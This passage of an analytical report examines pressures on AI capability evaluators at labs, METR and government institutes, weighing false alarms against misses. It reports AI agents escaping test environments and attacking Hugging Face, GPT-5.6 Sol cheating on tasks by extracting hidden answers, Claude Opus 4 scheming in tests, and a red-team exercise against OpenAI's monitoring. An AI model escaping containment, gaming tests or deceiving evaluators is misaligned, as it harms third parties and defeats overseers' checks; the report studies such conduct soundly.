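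Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, but he too had stepped down by April 2025. He said he had become an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare because years of management had taken him too far from hands-on work. OpenAI said it had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and had spread preparedness work across several teams.

Candela and Mądry both gave up a leading role in judging catastrophic risk, but no public evidence links either move to a decision he made in that role. Candela said he chose to move. Mądry's move to reasoning research was not necessarily a demotion, since it was an important area for OpenAI.

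Frequent changes of leadership could affect how the heads of an evaluation team weigh false alarms against misses. A head who stays for a year will probably be blamed if an alarm delays a launch, but if she misses a dangerous capability, her successor may be blamed instead. High turnover would therefore make alarms riskier for a head's career relative to misses, even if nobody intended it.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. According to a summary of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

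OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. OpenAI and the newspaper agree that different people lead work on different risks, but disagree about whether those people still make up a Preparedness team.

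The practical effect is hard to judge. An evaluator who works mainly with other biologists may have fewer colleagues to back her when she raises an alarm about a biological threat. But a head of safety who oversees every area may be better placed than the leader of a small separate team to take that alarm to the chief executive.

### OpenAI's disputes in 2024

Earlier disputes at OpenAI also involved disclosure. In April 2024 the company reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, for leaking. The team studied how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for very advanced AI, left in October. He said one reason was the limits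 on what he could publish. OpenAI then disbanded his team too.

That spring the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that included promises not to disparage the company. OpenAI said it was removing some of the harsher terms. In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking about the risks they saw. OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline for employees to raise concerns.

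Platformer pointed out that the letter came with few examples. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who helped organise it, gave the New York Times only one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. The agreements may have kept the signatories from giving stronger examples, or the signatories may not have had any. This is a general problem with evidence about career penalties, because people who are barred from speaking can't report how the restriction affected them.

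Resignations can change a company's decisions about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, even if the company punishes nobody. Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 OpenAI employees had been working on the safety of very advanced AI and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that people had individually given up.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of a team of 30 would warn about a model once it had a 5% chance of being over a threshold, while the other half would wait for a 50% chance. If 14 people leave and 12 of them come from the cautious half, only 3 of the remaining 16 would warn about a model with a 20% chance. The team's typical cut-off for warning has risen although nobody has changed their mind. Kokotajlo also thought that the majority's opinions and people's incentives shaped what counted as a reasonable view at OpenAI. If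 he was right, the three remaining cautious evaluators might also come to doubt themselves.

Losing cautious people makes a company's decisions worse only if their caution was justified. The prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the AI safety community exaggerated the threat. If they were right, some of those who left may have been prone to false alarms, and managers may have had good reason to give their views less weight.

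### Evidence from other companies

The clearest recent case at Anthropic is the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2026 he announced that he was leaving because he believed both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that two current employees publicly agreed with him, and *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) described one colleague who agreed as senior. Employees who expected to lose their jobs for sharing his view would probably have kept it to themselves.

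There is much less public evidence about capability evaluators at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The better-known cases at Google and Meta concern other kinds of risk. Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who worked on its AI ethics team, and Frances Haugen blew the whistle on harms from Meta's social media platforms. According to Platformer, such cases follow a common pattern. A company hires idealists to build safeguards, then loses interest as commercial pressure grows and cuts their funding. Some of them speak out, and the company breaks up the team while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

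The pattern resembles some of what happened at OpenAI, but a journalist drew it from a few conspicuous disputes. Teams that kept their funding and influence would not have made news. OpenAI has more known cases than its competitors, but this doesn't prove that it treats evaluators worse, because its staff may have talked to reporters more often.

### Whether anyone has paid for a wrong call

No public case shows an AI company punishing an evaluator for a false alarm or a miss. Penalties for disclosure are the best documented, because OpenAI itself gave that reason in 2026. OpenAI has also been accused of punishing people for unwelcome warnings, but it denies this and nobody has proved it.

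The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) provides the clearest example of an unwelcome warning. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed top executives because they thought OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests of how sophisticated they were. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed.

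The employees were publicly proved right, yet the report describes executives ignoring them, not punishing them. Being ignored is still a loss of influence, and people who expect it have less reason to email another warning. But this warning was about how OpenAI ran its tests, not a judgement that a model had crossed a threshold.

The same attack is a rare chance to see who is blamed for a public miss. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI overlooked or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. This was a containment failure, but a mistaken all-clear could lead to the same kind of failure. Some of the blame went to management. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, called for OpenAI's management to be replaced. OpenAI did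 not connect the October dismissals with the attack.

If executives take most of the blame for a visible miss, evaluators personally have less to fear from one. But executives who have just been through a scandal may demand more caution from the people below them, which would push evaluators towards false alarms.

The lack of known penalties for wrong calls is weak evidence that there are none. A manager who merely believes that an evaluator raised a false alarm might give her a poor review or leave her out of the next meeting, and people outside the company wouldn't hear about either. They are much more likely to notice when a company fires someone for a leak. Companies could learn more by comparing evaluators' promotions and departures after alarms with those after all-clears, though the sample would be small because evaluators have made so few calls about whether a model crossed a capability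 threshold.

Penalties for disclosure may also affect evaluators who raise alarms more than those who give an all-clear. An evaluator who raises an alarm and is overruled has a reason to seek support from an outside expert, a board member or a reporter, while one who gives an all-clear rarely needs outside support because the launch goes ahead as her managers hoped.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaders overrule 40% of alarms, a quarter of the overruled evaluators take the matter outside the company without clear permission, and the company fires half of those. An evaluator who raises an alarm then has a 5% chance of being fired, even if the alarm is correct. If the company also fires every evaluator whose miss comes to light, but only 2% of misses do, raising an alarm is two and a half times as likely to get an evaluator fired as missing a crossing.

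She can avoid that risk by accepting her managers' decision when they overrule her. Rules against disclosure would therefore discourage evaluators mainly from pursuing an alarm, and less from raising it. Clear permission to consult named outsiders would lower the risk without giving up confidentiality. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside groups.

### When companies welcome caution

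Some of the best evidence that OpenAI tolerated dissent comes from people it fired. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they could disagree openly until the week they were fired, and that the company encouraged them to draw on outside experts. They counted the Hugging Face investigation among their proudest achievements. Their letter was meant to defend that culture, so they had some reason to praise how it had been, but they had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI.

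The company has also taken costly precautions. After the attack, it paused training of its most advanced model and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the New York Times report. It had already accepted leaving computers idle in August, when it made its precautionary decision about Astra. An evaluator who raised an alarm in those months might have found leaders unusually willing to listen.

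Caution had also become respectable in the wider industry. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the July letter on pacing, and OpenAI used the same word in the title of its account of the August precaution. The research leader who defended the October dismissals told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations of the three who were dismissed.

Agreement of this kind causes a company little trouble until an evaluator applies it to a particular launch. If an evaluator has signed a petition for slower development, managers may suspect her of bias, as in Morris's model, and may even dismiss her alarms more easily. That could weaken the influence of the employees who take the danger most seriously. The size of this effect probably depends on how well the rest of the company can check their evidence.

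## What outside evaluators stand to lose

A developer can't fire an outside evaluator, but it can decline to invite her organisation back. It doesn't have to give a reason, and the public may never hear of the decision. The harm to the evaluator depends on what else she needs from the developer.

An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who grants it access to the model, who approves what it publishes, and where its staff work next. An organisation can be independent in some of these respects and not in others. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator could meet most of that standard and still owe its role to Anthropic, which chose to work with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and controls the access they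 need.

### Money, tokens and jobs

METR takes no money from AI companies, so a developer that disliked one of its reports could not stop it from paying its staff. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. It relies on donations from foundations and individuals, has support from the UK AI Security Institute, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

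METR accepts free tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge customers to process. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers "No", partly because METR accepts these tokens, which are the main thing the companies sell. The objection has some force, because METR uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for testing the companies' models. Losing them would slow that work or make METR pay for tokens. But METR has enough money to buy at least some of what it now gets free.

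Gyges also objects to the source of the donations. METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but concedes that this is impossible to prove. It is also unclear whether such donors would make METR more wary of false alarms or of misses. They may own part of Anthropic, but they fund research on AI risk because they worry about catastrophes, so a miss might anger them more than a delayed launch.

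METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally count as having a conflict of interest.

Outside evaluators and AI developers also hire from the same small pool. Beth Barnes of METR explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that judging developers' safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for the developers, so METR competes with developers for staff. A tester who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to embarrass it, although a record of finding real problems could also get her hired.

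Accenture has a more direct commercial interest. In December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use it. An alarming evaluation of Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Financial auditors have long faced the same problem when they sell consulting to the companies they audit.

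### The next invitation

METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research all need access to models before release, which donors can't buy for them. An evaluator without that access can still test public models, but its warnings come after the launch.

Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of inviting an evaluator back after each report. The evaluator can expect nine more engagements. If one harsh report lowers the chance of the next invitation to 60%, and the chance then returns to 90%, the evaluator can expect only six. An evaluator with no other clients would lose a third of its future work, while one with four such clients would lose 3 engagements out of 36, or 8%. But the harsh report may also make the other three clients less likely to invite the evaluator back. If the chance of each one's next invitation falls to 80%, the total loss doubles to 6 engagements, or 17%.

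Having several clients protects an evaluator only if they don't all react to the same report. The calculation also leaves out that dropping an evaluator may hurt the developer. Anthropic has said publicly that METR is working in its offices, so reporters would ask questions if METR left after a critical report.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. METR's staff write in the report that their work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. They set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant"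 to the main assessment.

Each of these decisions is defensible, and leaving out weak claims is good practice. But if unflattering claims had to be more solid than flattering ones, METR was in effect using a higher decision cut-off for bad news. The staff stand by their conclusions. Readers can't easily check whether the pressure affected only small matters, and the staff may not be able to either.

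A wish to please developers could also affect evaluators' larger judgments. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is roughly how long a human expert would need for a software task that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and about 71 hours (with a range of 13 to 11,400) if it excluded those attempts. METR published all three estimates and called none of them robust. It then judged, relying partly on other scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Nothing suggests that METR made this call to please OpenAI, but an evaluator who wanted to please a developer would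 have had a great deal of freedom here.

Apollo's experience suggests that evaluators can keep getting work after a harsh finding. In May 2025 it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model schemed and deceived so often in tests. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, and OpenAI was still using Apollo as an outside tester in 2026. Apollo's warning concerned an early version that Anthropic had not planned to sell in that form, so it hurt the company less than an alarm about a finished model would have.

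### A test of independence at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack in the summer of 2026 shows these pressures in more detail, because the investigators published the terms they worked under. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what OpenAI let them do. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

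METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. None of the questions covered how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how good its own inquiry was, or whether its planned remedies would help. Unfavourable findings on those three subjects would probably have hurt the company most.

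OpenAI originally planned to host the investigators on its premises for two days. It gave them about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast the investigators could run its models from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The investigators say the wider access greatly improved the report, so their complaints evidently worked. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, they would have had to publish a much weaker report or none.

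Even with six days, three people would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens long. They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One model they used was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

They could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could check how the model would behave in other circumstances. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

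OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could publicly describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They also edited the structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, but say they disclosed every redaction important to their conclusions.

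In a footnote, they admit they were "consciously aware" that the report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They again stand by their conclusions. The admission is some of the most direct evidence available that fear of losing access influences honest evaluators, who had little to gain by making it. Even an evaluator who cared only about safety might soften a report, because the public would learn less about the next incident if developers stopped inviting investigators.

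OpenAI kept working with outsiders afterwards. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits the investigation with informing the company's own analysis. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. That was three weeks after news broke that OpenAI had fired METR's technical contact there. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra after that. These engagements suggest that the August report did METR no lasting harm at OpenAI. But a company that invites outsiders to each exercise separately can still exclude them from the most important one.

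### Who approves the report

An evaluator with full access is of little use to the public if the developer can stop it from reporting what it finds. METR has described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that nobody should regard either model as audited. METR's contracts have since become more detailed, but their terms have not changed in a consistent direction.

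METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff to publish its report. METR understood informally that the staff were checking only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

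Anthropic had even more power over a review published on October 20. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the company could veto the whole publication. It used neither the veto nor its right to redact. Before the review came out, Anthropic had announced better terms for future work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff would have access comparable to an employee's and could publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

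In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They had the right to disclose the redactions and to say which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the developer could block |
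|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February to March | Each company's most capable internal models and non-public information | Non-public information about itself, and it could leave the pilot unannounced |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to METR's questions | Conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | About 1,300 transcripts, but not the main model | Non-public information, except the scope and terms |
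| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | The entire review |
| AI research at Anthropic, November | A private Risk Report and extensive internal data | Non-public information, but not the main conclusions |

Counting redactions is a poor way to compare evaluators' independence, because more access can lead to more redaction. Anthropic cut nothing from the October review, which was based on a single document, but cut a great deal from the November assessment, for which METR had seen far more. An evaluator that agreed to look only at public material could publish everything while knowing very little.

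METR also restricts its own staff. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts information into six levels of secrecy, limits knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, and tells staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. Companies would probably share less without such rules, but an employee who learned something alarming from confidential information could not use it in public unless the developer agreed.

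### The case for secrecy and the case against

Anthropic says it withholds some information from the public because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing it would protect Anthropic's lead, but might also serve safety if faster progress at less careful companies is a danger. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets. A company's lawyers would also have reason for caution, since a published finding that a model was over a threshold could later turn up in a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry.

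Critics answer that the same redactions remove what readers would need to judge the evaluator. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's Hugging Face investigators, makes a related argument in her own name in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that anyone could cleanly verify. She worries that the world would have to rely on opaque judgement.

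The November assessment illustrates her point. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. A financial auditor can keep a client's records private because other accountants know what the audit rules required the auditor to check. But if METR leaned too far towards an alarm or an all-clear on ambiguous evidence, outside experts could not tell.

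As a middle course, the evaluator can judge the redactions. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed whether the company's stated reasons for each kind of redaction were good. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers who trust METR can then know whether the missing material matters.

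Gyges would not settle for that, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Bank supervisors also work alongside a bank's employees, but they answer to the government and the bank can't send them away. Gyges adds that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to keep track of a company with thousands. The staffing problem is easier to fix, since $71 million will pay for more people but won't stop Anthropic from sending them away.

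### The cost of missing a danger

The pressures described so far mostly favour keeping the developer happy. But an outside evaluator also depends on its reputation, and METR in particular has no product to support it if that reputation suffers. If it cleared a model and someone then used that model for a serious attack, donors might doubt that its work was worth funding, and developers would gain little from showing its reports to the public.

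The clearest sign that METR is willing to give developers bad news is its judgment that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) made that judgment while agreeing with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low. An evaluator concerned only with being invited back could have published the agreement and left out the threshold judgment. The word "plausibly" also gives METR some protection if it is wrong.

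It is uncertain how much a miss would hurt an outside evaluator. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR called it reassuring that OpenAI had caught the model's overt misbehaviour, and praised the company's extensive monitoring. Less than two weeks later, agents running on Sol and another OpenAI model began using the message board from which they later attacked Hugging Face. This does not show that METR's threshold judgment was wrong, since that judgment was about automating AI research, and METR had warned that future models might learn to evade monitors. A hostile reader could still have made the report look naive, but OpenAI invited METR in to investigate within the month, and METR announced its $71 million in August. Any damage the reassurance did to METR's reputation was too small to show in either event.

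### Political pressure on government institutes

Government institutes depend on ministers, who decide their budgets, their leaders and what they may study. They don't need a developer's money or approval to pay their staff.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for attracting technology companies to Britain. When the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the same announcement, the government presented an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. An official who wanted such agreements to succeed might not welcome an alarm about a partner's newest model. But ministers, unlike a company's managers, would have to answer for an attack that their own institute had failed to foresee, which gives them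 a reason to want warnings.

American politics changed the US institute's job more sharply. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, which is part of his department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on national security, examine the AI systems of foreign adversaries, and guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. Staff who tested models for biological risk could do the same work as before, but they now worked for a body that was also meant to defend the industry they were testing against foreign regulation.

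The penalty for an alarm could depend on where a model comes from. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the findings showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The findings may well be right. But an equally alarming report on an American model would have been much less convenient for him, so the center's evaluators might want stronger evidence before publishing one.

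Government institutes can also depend on developers to invite them back. When the US institute signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, both companies joined voluntarily. Unlike METR, a government can pass a law to compel access. Until it does, its evaluators may have to stay on good terms with both ministers and developers.

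## When an alarm pays or a miss costs more

Most of the pressures on evaluators described so far favour an all-clear, but critics of the AI industry have argued since at least 2019 that raising the alarm brings rewards. The strongest form of the argument doesn't require anyone to lie. Reports on whether a model could help build a weapon make headlines only when they find that it could. Donors fund work on dangers that look real, and governments consult the people who found them. Since false alarms are also hard to expose, even a careful evaluator might set her cut-off for raising the alarm too low.

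### Rewards for striking results

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that people didn't intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers stood to win lasting fame and relied heavily on anecdotes. When a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, nobody had worked out how often such pairs of signs would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, who had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, reviewed videos of the training and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. After he published this, funding for the whole field collapsed, which shows how researchers can put themselves out of work by reporting a disappointing result.

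Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found similar weaknesses in the AI research. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a CAPTCHA, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model couldn't. In a study of sandbagging, experimenters told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, so the result may show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues think most safety researchers are sincerely worried, and that this tempts them to read too much into odd behaviour. They didn't test whether fame or funding had the same effect.

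These criticisms date from July 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any researcher staging it. They also apply more to claims about what models tend to do than to judgments about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If a model completes a dangerous task and the tester didn't do the hard parts, it has shown the ability, whatever the tester hoped to find.

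Exaggeration could still distort the field's priorities. harrymayne1 argues in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that tests direct scarce money and researchers to the worst threats, so a test that overstates one threat takes resources from the others. Some safety researchers answer that "scary demos" bring in enough new money and talent to make up for this. harrymayne1 accepts that they probably do, but lists other harms. Funders and the public may stop believing the field, the new money tends to stay with the threat that attracted it, and poor tests make it harder to tell whether safety work is succeeding.

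### The GPT-2 release

The accusation that AI companies advertise their models by calling them dangerous became prominent in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text, and said the company would withhold the full version because people could use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. OpenAI published a version about 8% of the size. The company called this decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

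François Chollet, who created a popular AI programming library, was among those who called this fear-mongering and a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, said the decision would hurt students and poorly funded academics while doing little to stop malicious groups from copying the model. According to The Next Web, another researcher, Matt Gardner, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had.

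Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that they weren't confident the model's good uses would outweigh the bad ones. Jack Clark, the company's policy director, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. Its partners had found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate, had built an open copy by August.

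GPT-2 doesn't count as a false alarm in the sense used here, because OpenAI had set no capability threshold and said only that misuse was possible. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) reports that Clark compared the decision to delay the release to a trade based on a correct idea but made at the wrong time. By 2024 anyone could train a similar model for about $20. Whatever OpenAI's motives, the warning made the company famous, and it lost little by waiting nine months to give the model away.

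### Fear-mongering and regulatory capture

Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, later helped found Anthropic, where they faced similar accusations. In October 2025 Clark described AI as a mysterious and somewhat unpredictable creature. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means getting regulators to serve an industry's interests. Sacks said the resulting state rules were damaging start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

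A month later Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a largely automated spying campaign, which it attributed to the Chinese state. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulators would eliminate open-source models, according to The Stack. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta gave away its models.

After Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, Sam Altman of OpenAI, a competitor, called the presentation "fear-based marketing", as Ding (2026) notes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. OpenAI itself was accused again in July, when social media users dismissed the Hugging Face attack as a marketing stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called that claim ridiculous, because OpenAI had failed for days to notice that its models were attacking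 a partner, and law enforcement got involved. The writer, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, allowed that OpenAI might gain by presenting the failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted that the gain was worth the risk.

The charge spread in September, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and independent testing. Experts and former government evaluators quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) said they seemed to want public favour and a say in their own oversight. Both companies also needed capital before selling shares to the public. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction distracted from present harms, such as the use of AI in war. Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, accused corporations of orchestrating a panic to get rules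 that protect the powerful.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) extended the charge to evaluators. The group, which campaigns against online censorship, argues that safety organisations publicise alarming incidents and that the resulting fear strengthens demands to give evaluators more power. It names METR as an organisation that stands to benefit. METR would indeed gain influence if governments required outside testing, but that doesn't show that any of its findings are wrong.

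In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that much of the criticism comes from industry insiders and political groups with their own interest in keeping AI unregulated.

Alexander (2026) gives the most detailed reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Former employees such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon risked or gave up large sums in shares to speak out.

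This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere, but sincere people can also respond to rewards. And a researcher who is right to worry about AI in general may still be wrong about whether the latest model can help a novice make a virus.

Warnings can also hurt the company that gives them. A government may take them literally. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the United States barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, a decision LeCun called mediaeval. Rivals may also react. In Ding's mathematical model, a laboratory with verified evidence of a danger decides whether to publish it. Publishing helps defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress, which may lead the rival to speed up. Advanced laboratories lose most from this, so they stay silent more often.

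A made-up example illustrates the effect of an outside reward for warnings. Suppose 60% of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and a rival speeds up only if a warning is at least 50% likely to come from an advanced laboratory. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 units and any other laboratory loses 1. Preparing a warning uses up between 0 and 10 units, with every amount equally likely.

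| Value of a warning to the laboratory | Dangers published | Warnings after which the rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 12% | 50% |
| 3 units | 18% | 75% |

A larger reward for warning leads laboratories to issue more warnings, and each one is more likely to intensify the race. Ding proves that if a laboratory gains nothing from warning except a lower risk of an accident, its warnings reduce that risk overall. If it also gains publicity or a subsidy, that reduction is no longer guaranteed. The model assumes that the evidence is verified, so it can't show whether rewards also produce false alarms.

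### Who becomes an evaluator

People who think AI is harmless rarely make a career of testing it for dangers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long treated AI catastrophe as a major concern. Summerfield and colleagues observe that most of the papers on AI scheming were written by a small, overlapping group of authors who belong to a close community that already expected very powerful AI soon.

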